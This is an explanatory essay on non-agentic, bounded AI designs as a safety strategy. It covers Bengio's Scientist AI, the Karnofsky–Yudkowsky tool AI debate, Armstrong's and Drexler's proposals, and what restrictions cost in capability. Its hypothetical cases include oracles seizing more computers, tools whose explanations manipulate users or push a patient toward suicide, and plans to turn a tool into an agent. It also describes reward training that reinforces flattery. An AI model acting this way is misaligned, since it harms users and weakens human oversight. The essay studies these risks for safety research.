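# Non-agentic, bounded-inference AI as a safety strategy, and what it costs in capability

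## What non-agentic and bounded mean

Non-agentic AI answers questions or estimates probabilities without selecting its outputs for their effects on the world. An agent, by contrast, chooses actions for their expected effect on some goal. A program that estimates how likely a molecule is to be toxic is non-agentic. A program that is told to find a new antibiotic, and then searches databases, writes code and orders materials until it has one, is an agent.

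Commercial AI development is moving strongly towards agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred experts, describes systems that pursue goals their users state in ordinary language, with tools such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. Some researchers want the most capable systems not to be agents. They worry that a capable agent may try to avoid being switched off and to gain more resources, whatever goal it started with, because both make almost any goal easier to reach. A system without goals would have no such reason to do either. Holden Karnofsky gave an early version of the idea in 2012, when he contrasted tools with agents, and the most developed current version is the "Scientist AI" of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues. Such proposals usually include bounded inference, which means drawing conclusions under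 set limits. Whether the restriction works, and how much less useful it makes the system, depends a good deal on exactly what it restricts.

### Three properties of an agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three properties, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions available to a system and the range of outputs it can choose from. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious but unable to move, may be very intelligent but have no affordances. Goal-directedness is the tendency to choose outputs that bring about a particular outcome.

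That last property, goal-directedness, is the hardest to define. The paper proposes a symmetry test, under which a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, does not qualify if it is trained only to fit the observations, but it does if its builder gives one category twice the weight of the other. A cancer screen tuned to miss few tumours therefore has a preference too. Because the threshold is so low, the degree of goal-directedness is nearly always more interesting than whether a system has any.

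Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three properties to escape human control, so that removing any one of them would deal with most risks of that kind. This is an argument from the definition of an agent, and nobody has tested it on systems of the power they have in mind. It does give a convenient way to sort the proposals:

- The Scientist AI keeps intelligence, aims to eliminate goal-directedness, and cuts affordances down to the reporting of probabilities. Its designers remove two properties where they think one would do, for the sake of redundancy.
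- Karnofsky's tool gives up the affordance of acting. It works out which action would be best and displays the result to a person.
- Older work on "oracles", question-answering systems in a sealed environment, also went after affordances. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe it as an attempt to contain a superintelligence that already exists, whereas they want to train a system that is unlikely to develop preferences in the first place.
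- Narrow AI, such as a system for driving or for reading medical scans, limits intelligence to one field and may leave the other two properties in place.

It is easier to check that a program lacks certain tools or outputs than that it lacks goals. An engineer can list a program's tools and outputs and remove some of them. If training has produced goal-directedness, it lies somewhere in a neural network's billions of numbers, and no comparable list exists. Proposals that rely on the absence of goals must therefore be justified by how the system was built, and most of the dispute over them is about that justification.

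### Five bounds

The word "bounded" covers five separate limits. One can hold while another fails.

A bound on questions and answers fixes what a user may ask and what form the reply takes. The Scientist AI accepts a context X and a statement Y and returns a single number, the probability of Y given X. A model that returns such probabilities is a predictor. The bound also requires that each question have only one correct answer. Probability theory defines P(Y | X) as P(X and Y) divided by P(X). If X is impossible, both quantities are zero and any number fits the definition. Bengio and colleagues consider this dangerous because a system that may return any number could return one that moves events in some direction. They would have the system reject such questions.

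A bound on procedure requires a fixed rule, one that people lay down in advance and the system cannot alter. Bayes' rule is the main example. It takes a starting probability for each theory, the prior, and multiplies it by the probability of the data if that theory were true:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

The resulting probabilities are the posterior. Nobody can carry out this calculation over every possible theory, so in practice a neural network approximates it. The rule specifies which probabilities the network should output, but how the network computes them depends on training. A system that follows a fixed rule can also have a goal. For example, a chess program can follow a set algorithm exactly as it searches the tree of possible moves for ones that help it win.

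A bound on computation limits the time or the number of steps that a system may spend on a question. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computation makes agents more dangerous, because elaborate harmful plans take a lot of it. But they expect more computation to make their own design safer and more accurate, because it should bring the network closer to the one correct posterior. They would even let it deliberate longer over hard questions. Capping computation therefore improves safety in some designs but hinders it in others.

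A bound on memory makes the predictor in the 2026 paper "stateless", meaning that its output depends only on the current query and not on any record of earlier ones. The rationale is that an agent has to keep track of its goal to pursue it. That is true, but the network's weights also persist between queries, so a goal that training had put in them would remain despite the bound. Anyone who builds software around the model can also undo the bound by pasting old answers into new queries.

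The final bound is on learning from the effects of answers. Consequence-invariant training never favours a model because of what its deployed answers would cause. It uses a fixed body of data, and developers may not choose between saved versions of the model based on how each performed after release. Bengio and colleagues do allow observed consequences to enter the dataset for a later training run, as ordinary records of what happened. The model may also predict the effects of its answers.

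*Bounded AI might be viable*, a March 2025 LessWrong post by Mateusz for the research group Convergence Analysis, uses "bounded" differently. Mateusz calls an AI system bounded if people can justifiably say that its capabilities and effects stay within a chosen domain. Such a system may plan and act inside the domain. The post lists required and forbidden abilities for each application. For example, an assistant for drug research must understand the literature and design laboratory tests, but must not be good at modelling human psychology or at the computer engineering needed to copy itself elsewhere. This limits the range of the system's capabilities and is separate from the five bounds above. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is bounded in both senses, while the drug research assistant is bounded only in Mateusz's. Mateusz also raises the open question of whether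 skills can be separated this neatly, since in humans a general factor of intelligence links abilities across fields.

### How a language model acquires its behaviour

Most current general-purpose AI systems contain a large language model, a neural network that produces text. Developers first pretrain the network by giving it passages from an enormous collection of text, having it assign a probability to each word that might come next, and adjusting its weights (the strengths of the connections between its units) to make the actual next word slightly more probable. This reduces the sum of −log p over all the words, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct word. Repeating the process over billions or trillions of examples, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, produces a base model. The sum depends only on how well the network predicts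 existing text, not on the effects its output might have, so Bengio and colleagues do not count a base model as goal-directed. They add, however, that the text comes from people, who have goals, so a model that continues it well will sometimes write as a person with a goal would. A user can also write a goal into the prompt.

Pretraining raises the probability of recorded data, whereas outcome-based reinforcement learning raises E[R], the average reward R over the model's own outputs. The model makes an attempt, the result is scored, and training makes the behaviour that led to reward more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects which answers people prefer. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The reward does not specify how to obtain it, so if raters like flattering answers, training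 reinforces flattery along with accuracy. Bengio and colleagues think this creates pressure towards "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. The pressure may differ between kinds of reward. A reward for a correct proof depends little on the world outside the proof, whereas a rater's approval is already an effect on a person. The 2026 paper rules out only reinforcement learning whose reward induces a preference over future states of the world. This distinction affects how much capability the restriction gives up because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use.

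### One task, five designs

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 candidate drug compounds and the money to test fifty of them. Five kinds of software could help it choose.

The simplest is a rule-based checker. A programmer writes down chemists' rules of thumb, such as an upper limit on molecular weight and a list of toxic fragments, and the program rejects every compound that breaks one. All five bounds hold, and the chemists decide which of the remaining compounds to test. But the program has almost no intelligence, so it will pass a poisonous compound if nobody listed the fragment that makes it poisonous.

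A trained predictor learns such regularities from data. *TxGemma* (Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of Google models whose predictive members learned from about seven million examples. Each example pairs a question, such as whether a given molecule crosses from the blood into the brain, with an answer in a set format. The largest model matched or nearly matched the best specialised model on 50 of 66 drug-development tasks, and beat it on 26 of them. Chemists still choose what to ask and what to test. The bounds on answers, computation, memory and feedback hold much as they do for the checker, but the bound on procedure holds only from outside, because no person wrote the steps that lead from molecule to answer. The results are good evidence that a predictor without agency can be useful, but the tasks consist of prediction, so the inability to act is no disadvantage.

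With a question-answering system, such as the conversational versions of TxGemma, the chemist can ask why a compound looks toxic and get an explanation in prose. The bound on answers is very loose, because free text can recommend, omit and persuade, which a single probability can do only crudely. The conversation serves as a memory until the chemist closes it. If the developer has also trained the model on users' approval, as is common for chat systems, the bound on feedback is gone too. The chemist still chooses each next step, at least formally, but someone who always follows the advice has handed over more of the choice than the design suggests.

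In a fixed workflow, a programmer strings several model calls together. One call might summarise the literature on each compound, another estimate its toxicity, and a third its potency. Ordinary code then ranks the compounds and passes on the top fifty. Willison's *Building effective agents* quotes Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of the AI company Anthropic, who distinguish workflows from agents, in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The programmer of a workflow chooses every step in advance, but the final line of code could still send the order to the laboratory without human review. The system would then have a way to affect the world, even though no model in it had chosen to act.

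An agent is given an aim and chooses the steps. Agentic-Tx, the agentic member of the TxGemma family, runs a general language model in a loop. The model writes a line of reasoning, calls one of eighteen tools, reads the result and decides what to do next. The tools include the TxGemma predictors, literature search and chemical databases, but not a laboratory. An agent that ordered the tests itself would have that tool too. Mateusz's laboratory assistant is close to this, though a person or a non-AI program assesses each experiment before it runs. In this kind of system, the model chooses each step and carries results forward to the next, and the only bounds left are a budget and a list of tools.

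| Design | Questions and answers | Procedure | Computation | Memory between questions | Learning from effects | Who chooses the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | Bounded | Fixed and written out | Bounded | None | None | Chemist |
| Trained predictor | Bounded | Fixed, but learned | Bounded | None | None | Chemist |
| Question-answering system | Any text | Fixed, but learned | Bounded per reply | Within a conversation | Depends on training | Chemist |
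| Fixed workflow | Bounded at each call | Order of calls fixed | Bounded | Only what the code passes on | Depends on the models inside | Programmer, in advance |
| Agent that orders tests | Open | Chosen as it goes | Budget only | Throughout the task | Depends on training | Model |

One design falls between the last two rows. Bengio and colleagues propose to choose experiments by expected information gain, which is how much a test's result should reduce uncertainty among competing theories. People run the chosen test, add the result to the data, and repeat the calculation. The procedure is adaptive, meaning that each step depends on earlier results, but the rule for choosing experiments never changes. Adapting to results therefore does not require a model that decides for itself how to proceed. The design also does not fit neatly within the definition of a non-agentic system, because the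 rule selects experiments for their effect on what is known. Bengio and colleagues concede part of this point when they warn against plans that would raise the apparent gain by tampering with the sources of information.

### Where agency can enter

The table describes whole systems, and agency can get into a system at three different places.

Agency can enter through training when the process selects models for the effects of their outputs. Suppose the laboratory retrains its predictor each month and keeps whichever version had the best record on the compounds it recommended. A version that steered the chemists towards easy, predictable compounds would score well, so the selection would reward steering even though nobody had asked for it.

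A trained model can be agentic if its weights encode a goal. Such a goal could come from reinforcement learning or from imitating human text, so clean training data and a harmless objective do not rule it out on their own. The model could have goals even if its user only sees it answer questions.

Agency can also come from the surrounding system. A scaffold is the code that calls a model, passes its outputs on and may act on them. If a scaffold repeatedly asks a predictor what a determined agent would do next, carries out the answer and reports back what happened, the whole system is an agent, even if the predictor has no goals. Mateusz argues that, in general, the joint system determines the effects that matter, not the model alone. Bengio and colleagues place whatever agency is needed in human-readable code or in people, and use the predictor as a guardrail, which blocks an output or action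 when its predicted risk of harm is too high. Their safety argument covers the predictor but not agentic scaffolds built on it.

Evidence about one of these places does not transfer to the others. A proof about training does not cover a scaffold written later, and a coding agent deleting files does not show that the model inside it had a goal of its own.

### The two questions

Suppose two systems have the same knowledge and reasoning power, but one is an agent and the other operates under stated bounds. The safety question is whether the bounded system is less likely to pursue an outcome that nobody specified, once it is in use with the code and people around it. Deliberate misuse and honest mistakes can also do great harm, but they are outside this question, and the 2026 paper excludes them too.

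The cost question concerns capability cost, the loss in accuracy, range of tasks, speed or money that a restriction causes. For a given set of tasks it is the difference

cost = V(unrestricted) − V(restricted),

where V is performance with the same underlying model, the same data and the same computation. Human labour belongs in the sum. If a chemist needs an hour to review each of fifty tests that an agent would have ordered unaided, the restriction costs fifty hours of a chemist's time even when the choice of compounds is identical.

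Published comparisons often fail to meet this standard. Wang and colleagues report that Agentic-Tx scored 52.3% higher, in relative terms, than OpenAI's o3-mini on the chemistry and biology questions of a difficult exam. But Agentic-Tx runs on Google's Gemini 2.5, so the figure combines the effect of letting the model choose its tools with the difference between the two models. Separating these effects would require running Gemini 2.5 twice on the same questions, once free to choose its tools and once with the order of tool calls fixed in advance.

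## Design arguments about systems that only advise

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a review of the Singularity Institute, a small research group that expected advanced AI to be an agent and hoped to give that agent the right goals. He complained that the group had neglected a safer kind of system, a tool that gives advice. A user of the forum LessWrong reposted this part of the review as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012). Nobody then had a system on which to compare tools with agents, so Karnofsky and his critics reasoned about how an advice-giving program would have to work.

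### Karnofsky's tool

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance, likely traffic and so on, and displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, change the settings to get another, or ignore it. He saw no reason why a program with general intelligence could not work in the same way. His case rests on three premises:

- Calculating the best action is separable from executing it. An agent works out which action would maximise some quantity P, given a set of data D, and then carries that action out. Programmers can write these as two steps.
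- The second step can be "report" instead of "execute". The program then displays the action, its likely intermediate results and the other actions that scored well.
- A reporting program has no reason to deceive. Neither of its steps is an instruction to maximise P in the world, so it gains nothing if the user follows the advice.

Karnofsky believed that nearly all existing software allowed the separation, though he was less confident that intelligence inherently involves separate steps. He also distinguished his tool from an oracle, which in the discussions he had seen was a system with its own goals, kept in a box against its will. A tool would have no goals and so would not need to be confined.

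A year earlier, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, had discussed the same design as a few lines of pseudo-code. The program turns the user's request into a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. For each possible action, a prediction function estimates the outcome from a fixed body of data, and the utility function scores that outcome. The program then reports the highest-scoring action, with forecasts for different times and conditions. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function would have to do anything people and computers couldn't already do, and he asked which part worried Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Tallinn named the prediction function, which he later compared to a rug with all the potential problems swept under it.

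### Separating calculation from action

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, answered a few weeks after the review. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, began with the loop over all possible actions, which no practical planner can run. Even a road network contains far too many routes. A standard method, A* search, builds up partial routes from the starting point and always extends the one with the lowest value of

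g + h,

where g is the cost of the route so far and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. If h never overestimates, A* finds the cheapest route. A faster version, weighted A*, uses g + w·h with w greater than 1, which makes the search head more directly for the destination. It guarantees only that the route costs at most w times the minimum. With w = 1.5 and a best route of 60 minutes, the program may return any route of up to 90 minutes. Which of them the driver sees depends on details of the algorithm that the driver never chose.

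This matters little for driving routes, but two plans for ending an epidemic could score about equally well and differ enormously in side effects that the utility function leaves out. Which plan the program returns would then depend on its search method. Yudkowsky expected a general planner's answers to depend on both the utility function and the kinds of plans its algorithm can easily generate. This does not give the program a goal of its own, but it means that a person who understands the request and the utility function still cannot predict what sort of plan the program will produce.

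He also doubted that calculation on hard problems would stay a self-contained step. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution to a Rubik's Cube, but there is no simple measure of how far apart two positions are. By Yudkowsky's account, finding a method that solves any position in at most twenty moves took thirty years of mathematics and programming, and people had to invent new algorithms and run them on a cluster of computers. A program that outdid them would have to do original research and write its own code. In a 2008 essay, he had claimed more generally that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. Tallinn raised a similar worry, asking what an oracle would do with a really hard question, such as whether a given program ever halts, and what would stop it from seizing more computers to work on it.

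Karnofsky found the claim about goals vague. His tool takes its data as fixed, and if more data would help, it recommends collecting them and leaves the decision to a person. That answer seems right but incomplete. A* and programs that search for proofs also choose what to examine next, but their choices concern only the calculation itself. Such choices become dangerous when the program can act outside the calculation, for instance by renting computers or running experiments. A programmer can withhold those abilities, but then a person must carry out every step that needs them, and on problems like the Cube those steps may be most of the work.

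### Checking the advice

A tool is safe only if somebody examines its advice before acting on it, and Yudkowsky thought people often could not do so. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, might recommend a pawn move, but the full explanation would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, no human can verify that the protein will fold as the planner predicts.

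However, a person who cannot follow the reasoning can sometimes test the result. A laboratory can make the protein and try it on cells in a dish. A simple program can check a formal proof that is far too long for anyone to read. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger against, say, a plan to reorganise a country's banks, because most of the evidence about such a plan arrives after people have acted on it. Unfortunately, people would most like advice better than their own judgment on large, irreversible decisions like this one.

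The obvious remedy is to require plans that the user can understand. But somebody must then specify what makes an explanation good.

### Explanations as actions

Yudkowsky tried to spell out what a program would have to compute to "describe the consequences of the plan to the user", an instruction that sounds harmless in English. The program would model the user and the world, predict how closely the user's beliefs would match reality after each possible explanation, and select the explanation with the best match. Such a program is an agent, even though it can act only through speech, because it chooses its outputs for their effect on a person.

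Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with an example from a LessWrong commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is near and unavoidable, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide. This gets rid of the disease at no cost, and the forecast comes true partly because the program made it. A rule that rewards accurate beliefs does not exclude this answer. A rule that rewards good results for the patient may lead the program to say something false that produces them, and a rule that rewards happiness may lead it to talk the patient into taking drugs. Yudkowsky did not claim that any of these failures was certain, but he thought each showed how much the phrase "just make suggestions" leaves unspecified.

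Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute found the same difficulty in summaries. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) imagines an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and finds two plans, to kill everyone or to cure all diseases. An agent might kill everyone, whereas people reading a tool's list would pick the cure. But he expected real plans to consist of instructions to run this algorithm, fund that laboratory and email that politician, so the reader would depend entirely on the summary. Suppose the designers define a good summary as one that people in the future will agree was good. A plan that kills everyone might then qualify under the summary "cure all humans", depending on how the program interprets agreement. People also couldn't train the program by comparing its summaries, because they would need to know what the plans really were. They could use toy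 problems and spot checks, but Armstrong considered these weak protection for plans that affect the whole future.

Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky in the comments that the display need not be optimised. A fixed algorithm could print the plan in readable form, and another could answer questions about its effects. People would examine the output, adjust the program until the plan looked safe, and carry out the plan by other means. His example was AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI's predictions combine a vast range of possible programs, which might represent the world as atoms, fields or anything else. These programs have only their forecasts of raw sensory data in common, so a printing algorithm would have no shared representation of the world to translate. The display must also select which consequences to show,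 because a full list would never end. If one plan for rescuing a grandmother from a fire destroys her music collection and another does not, the display has to include that difference.

Yudkowsky conceded that someone might build a superhuman planner whose thoughts could be translated without any reasoning about what people understand, though he thought this would be at least hard. Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps already does this, since its map is easy to read even though nobody could make sense of its raw calculations. The example works only because programmers knew in advance what every answer would consist of. A route is a list of roads, and drawing them requires no reasoning about what the driver understands. The claim that a reporting program has no reason to deceive is therefore sound when the answers have a known form and the display is fixed. For plans in unrestricted prose,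 whether it holds depends on how the program chooses its words.

### Scoring a plan or scoring a message

Commenters on Armstrong's post separated two calculations that the word "tool" can cover:

best plan = the a that maximises E[U | people carry out a]

best message = the m that maximises E[U | people read m]

U is the outcome's score and E its expected value. If engineers ask for a sturdy bridge, the plan calculation finds the design that would be sturdiest if built, and a separate step reports it. The message calculation finds the words most likely to lead to a sturdy bridge, which may exaggerate the danger of the old one. Karnofsky meant the plan calculation. A commenter on his objection noticed that the pseudo-code fits either one, because its prediction function could estimate what happens if people implement an action or what happens if the program outputs it.

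Even the way a tool scores plans can reintroduce persuasion. Armstrong imagines a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. People would stop after the first deaths, so a tool that forecasts realistically gives the plan a low score. The top-scoring plans are then ones that nobody will stop, either because they are good or because they are seductive. A tool that assumes people will finish whatever they start doesn't favor seductive plans. It leaves the murderous plan near the top of the list, where readers can see it and reject it. But its advice is less practical, because it ignores whether people have the patience or political support to see a plan through. The safer calculation is therefore less capable, and the user has to add those constraints by hand.

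### The plan to build an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong (2014) makes a further argument that involves no deception. A good plan uses the resources available to the person who asked for it, and one of those is the AI itself, which is clever and works fast. For almost any goal, then, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter. The plan need not say so openly. It might recommend a complicated project that ends in an agent, or one that has people return to the tool for instructions at every step.

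Several commenters answered that this assumes the agency it is supposed to explain. They understood a tool to be passive, so if someone tells it to complete a finite task and stop, it has no reason to create something that carries on. One of them remarked that Google Maps does not give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong replied that the instruction "suggest a plan and stop" does not prevent the suggested plan from being one to build an agent. He also said he could construct a toy case in which a tool's top plan is to become an agent, and that the main question was how far this case generalises.

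The commenters have a point about Armstrong's wording. He writes that a tool might be "motivated" to conceal its plan, but a ranking of plans doesn't give the tool a motive. Most of his argument still holds without that word. If a shopkeeper asks a chatbot for the cheapest way to handle two hundred customer emails a day, "connect a chatbot to the mailbox" is a sensible reply, as it would be if it came from a book. The surrounding system becomes an agent only when a person chooses to act on that advice, and they may have good reasons to. Programmers could remove every such plan from the list of actions if they could recognise them all, but they might then be withholding the best advice.

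### Oracles, services and minds without goals

Other proposals tried to avoid these problems by restricting more than the final step. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses various methods of controlling an oracle and finds considerable challenges even in this narrow approach. Karnofsky objected that the paper assumes from the start that the oracle is an agent. This fairly describes the problem they chose, so their work is most relevant to designers who cannot be sure that their system has no goals.

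A commenter on *Tools versus agents* suggested an oracle for mathematics alone. It receives a set of axioms and a statement, searches for a proof or disproof as fast as it can, and then returns to its initial state, keeping nothing between runs. It has a goal and may design new programs inside its virtual computer, but it has no information about the outside world. Another commenter replied that this lack of information also limits the oracle's usefulness. Engineering would require physics, and many other problems would require knowledge of the Earth and its people, which the commenter expected to bring the danger back.

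In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, argues that a large collection of separate AI services, each performing a bounded task such as translation or circuit design, could together do everything people hope to get from one general agent. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep improving without any single system rewriting itself. Its products would include agents, but it would not need an agent to run it.

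Critics of agents had warned that a superintelligence told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap test subjects. Drexler replies that no developer would treat cancer research as a single task. Some services would model cells, others would design experiments or compare proposals, and people would decide on funding, tests on living subjects and treatment, as law and medical ethics already require. Developers would select each service for performance at its own task, so activity outside that task would waste effort and tend to disappear. Drexler also argues that a system can optimise the results of the actions it proposes without optimising its message to make the client choose one of them. It can present several options whose benefits, drawbacks and risks cannot be reduced to one score.

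Selection for performance protects the user only if the measure of performance captures what the user needs. Drexler acknowledges that competition for market share could favour services that people find irresistible but that harm them. He also concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that services working together might develop agent-like behaviour nobody intended, and that advanced services would make dangerous agents easier to build. His model shows that broad capability does not require a single agent, but it does not establish how large numbers of connected services would behave.

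Karnofsky had accused the institute of assuming that advanced AI would have goals. A common defence of that assumption uses coherence arguments, which hold that anyone whose preferences violate expected utility theory will accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. On this reasoning, a very intelligent system would avoid such losses and must therefore maximise some utility function. Shah (2019) rejects this step in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*. Shah argues that coherence arguments apply only to a system that already has preferences, and that a program can select actions without rating their consequences. Fitting a utility function to the program's behaviour doesn't show that it has goals, since one can be fitted to any behaviour. A commenter gave the example of a rock, which perfectly maximises a utility function that measures how well it obeys the laws of physics.

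Shah thought advanced AI would quite likely have goals by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient, and he did not claim to know how to build the alternatives. One alternative he listed pairs a planning service, trained to produce good plans within an hour, with an execution service that takes the next step during another hour and leaves instructions for its successor. Neither service optimises over the long term, but the pair might, depending on the instructions they pass along.

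In the discussion under Shah's post, a commenter proposed an oracle that never considers the effects of its own answers. It would search its model of the world for a fixed number of steps and return its best guess. The commenter reasoned that it could not deceive anyone, because deception requires a model of how the listener will react. This seems too strong. A moth's eyespots frighten birds even though the moth has no model of a bird, because predators ate more of the moths without eyespots. Training that rewards answers for their effect on readers could produce misleading answers in the same way, so the design would need to exclude such training as well. The commenter considered how to build the oracle an open question.

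### A loop around a predictor

Karnofsky's printing algorithm and the oracle with a set number of steps both rely on a fixed rule. It is tempting to infer that a system which only follows fixed rules must behave predictably. Language models are a clear counterexample. A program draws one token, or piece of a word, according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The rule is the same every time and mentions no goal. A programmer can nevertheless make an agent by putting a short loop around it:

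1. Write a document that states an aim, lists the available commands (search the web, edit a file, send an order) and ends with a request for the next command.
2. Send the document to the model, draw a token, add it to the document, and repeat until the model produces a marker that ends the reply.
3. Find the command in the new text.
4. Run it.
5. Add the result to the document.
6. If the text does not say that the task is finished and some budget remains, return to step 2.

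These steps and the model's weights stay the same while the program runs, but the sequence of commands depends on the results of earlier ones. If a search fails, the program adds the failure to the document, and the most likely continuation of a document about someone pursuing a goal is often another attempt.

Tallinn described this construction in 2011, before such models existed. He warned that a safe oracle was unstable because anyone could connect it to a "trivial" master program with a measurable goal. His example was a program that repeatedly asks the oracle which data packets to send over the internet in order to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the extension was probably trivial. He was more worried about a person using the oracle to seize power, and he thought no reasonable person would be tempted to connect Google Maps to a car's steering.

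The loop also works with a predictor that returns a single probability instead of text, like the Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose. A program can list candidate commands, ask for the probability that the aim will be achieved given each command and the record so far, run the command with the highest probability, add the result to the record and repeat. The program becomes a more effective agent as the predictor becomes more accurate. This is Karnofsky's pseudo-code with "report" changed to "execute" and the steps put in a loop.

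### When a fixed rule does limit behaviour

An engineer can deduce from the sampling rule that the program will emit one token at a time from a known vocabulary, but this rules out very little. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a reply of only 100 tokens can take 10^500 forms, including working code and instructions for a chemist. A computer processor's instruction set is also fixed, and an engineer cannot predict from it what the next program will do.

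A fixed rule limits behaviour when the possible outputs are few and someone has specified what each of them does. A spam filter has two outputs, so whatever it computes internally, the worst it can do is put every message in the wrong folder. A chess program must choose among the legal moves, usually a few dozen, and none of them affects anything off the board. Its programmers can be sure of this even though they can't predict its play. Yudkowsky remarks that people could build Deep Blue to win without knowing its exact moves. A commenter on his reply contrasted such a program, which uses a simple method to search a narrow representation of a board, with a system that generates new ideas and writes programs to test them. The commenter judged the second system much more effective and much riskier.

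Both conditions have to hold for the system as a whole. If the filter deletes messages instead of moving them, the worst case is more harmful, even though the filter still has only two outputs. A thousand yes-or-no answers can form about 10^301 different sequences. A model that only answers yes or no could still control the loop if another component suggested commands and the program ran the first one the model approved. To rely on a small set of outputs, an engineer therefore has to count what the whole system can do to the world, including anything that users later connect to it. This count is easy for a spam filter but impossible to complete for a general adviser, because its users may do anything with its answers.

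### What an argument from design can settle

One coherent case can refute a claim that something must happen or can never happen. The loop refutes the claim that a system built on a non-agentic model is itself non-agentic, and the spam filter refutes the claim that every useful AI system must have goals in the world. Such cases also expose details missing from a proposal, such as whether Karnofsky's prediction function assumes that people will carry out the plan.

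These arguments cannot show how likely a failure is, and the participants mostly fell back on analogies when they tried. Karnofsky expected general AI to resemble ordinary software, which people test and improve through readable displays. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis", in which everybody picks a different set of past cases. As an example of a program that nobody could easily interpret, he offered the blend of 107 algorithms that won the Netflix Prize, a film-recommendation contest. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good displays for understanding it, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had checked.

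Tallinn and Karnofsky had similarly failed to agree on probabilities. In Tallinn's summary, Karnofsky was more than 99% confident that the first general AI would be a tool, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to make another kind of AI. Karnofsky said this summary was not exact but was close enough for their purposes. Tallinn put the probability below 10% because so many conditions had to hold at once, and probably below 1% after weighing other evidence. Karnofsky attributed the disagreement to different intuitions about how people would use such a system and how to handle uncertainty. They had even less information about what the prediction function would contain. Karnofsky pictured programmers working out how human prediction works and implementing it on faster hardware. Developers now train their predictors instead, so the pseudo-code around a network cannot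 show whether the network has goals.

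## A formal safety argument for a predictor trained without regard to consequences

Anyone who wants a trained predictor without goals has to control what the training selects. Yoshua Bengio first proposed "AI scientists" of this kind on 7 May 2023, in an essay that *Annotated reply to Bengio's "AI Scientists"*, a forum post, discusses section by section. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues expanded the idea into the Scientist AI, which combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that answers questions. Their argument used no equations. They expected more computing power to bring the system closer to the correct posterior, so they claimed hard safety guarantees in the limit of unlimited computation.

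No real training run reaches that limit, and a system could become dangerous on the way there. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe the problem as a path between two harmless points. Training starts from a network with random weights and heads toward the ideal posterior, neither of which has coherent goals. The difficulty is keeping the network from picking up goals in between. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues is mainly about this path. It gives an upper bound, which applies at every step, on the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor. Both papers are from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025.

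### From text to probabilities

To keep the predictor from imitating the goals of the people who wrote its training text, the Scientist AI design starts by contextualizing the data. A program rewrites "X" as "someone claimed X" and attaches the source, place and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record that the society made this claim is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proved statements keep the plain factual form. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, so it becomes a record that a particular person said hello.

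Fornasiere and colleagues imagine that people flood the internet with text saying the Earth is flat. A language model trained on that text would start to repeat the claim, whereas a predictor trained on contextualized data would only learn more about the people who make it. Such a predictor likewise treats a threat or a plea in its data as behaviour to explain rather than a pattern to continue.

Contextualization so far has a list of requirements but no algorithm. Because the safety argument needs a predictor trained only on contextualized data, a developer could not start from an existing language model. They would have to convert an enormous body of text and then pay for a full training run, and both should count in estimates of how much capability the strategy gives up.

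The second stage is the predictor, Q, whose answer Q(y | x) estimates the posterior probability of a statement y in a context x. Training minimises an objective J(Q) that equals zero only when every answer matches the posterior. This leaves a gap, because outside mathematics and laboratory science nearly all the records are of people making claims, but users will ask whether those claims are true.

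A component called the Explainer fills this gap. It proposes unobserved statements, or latent variables, that might account for a record. Whenever the record contains someone's claim that x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among its proposals. Suppose forty research groups in different countries report that a drug lowers blood pressure. One fact about the drug would explain all forty reports, whereas forty unrelated stories about the groups' motives would be a much longer explanation, and the prior gives shorter explanations a higher probability. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually provide the shorter explanation. They suggest testing this assumption with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask what is true or what people say.

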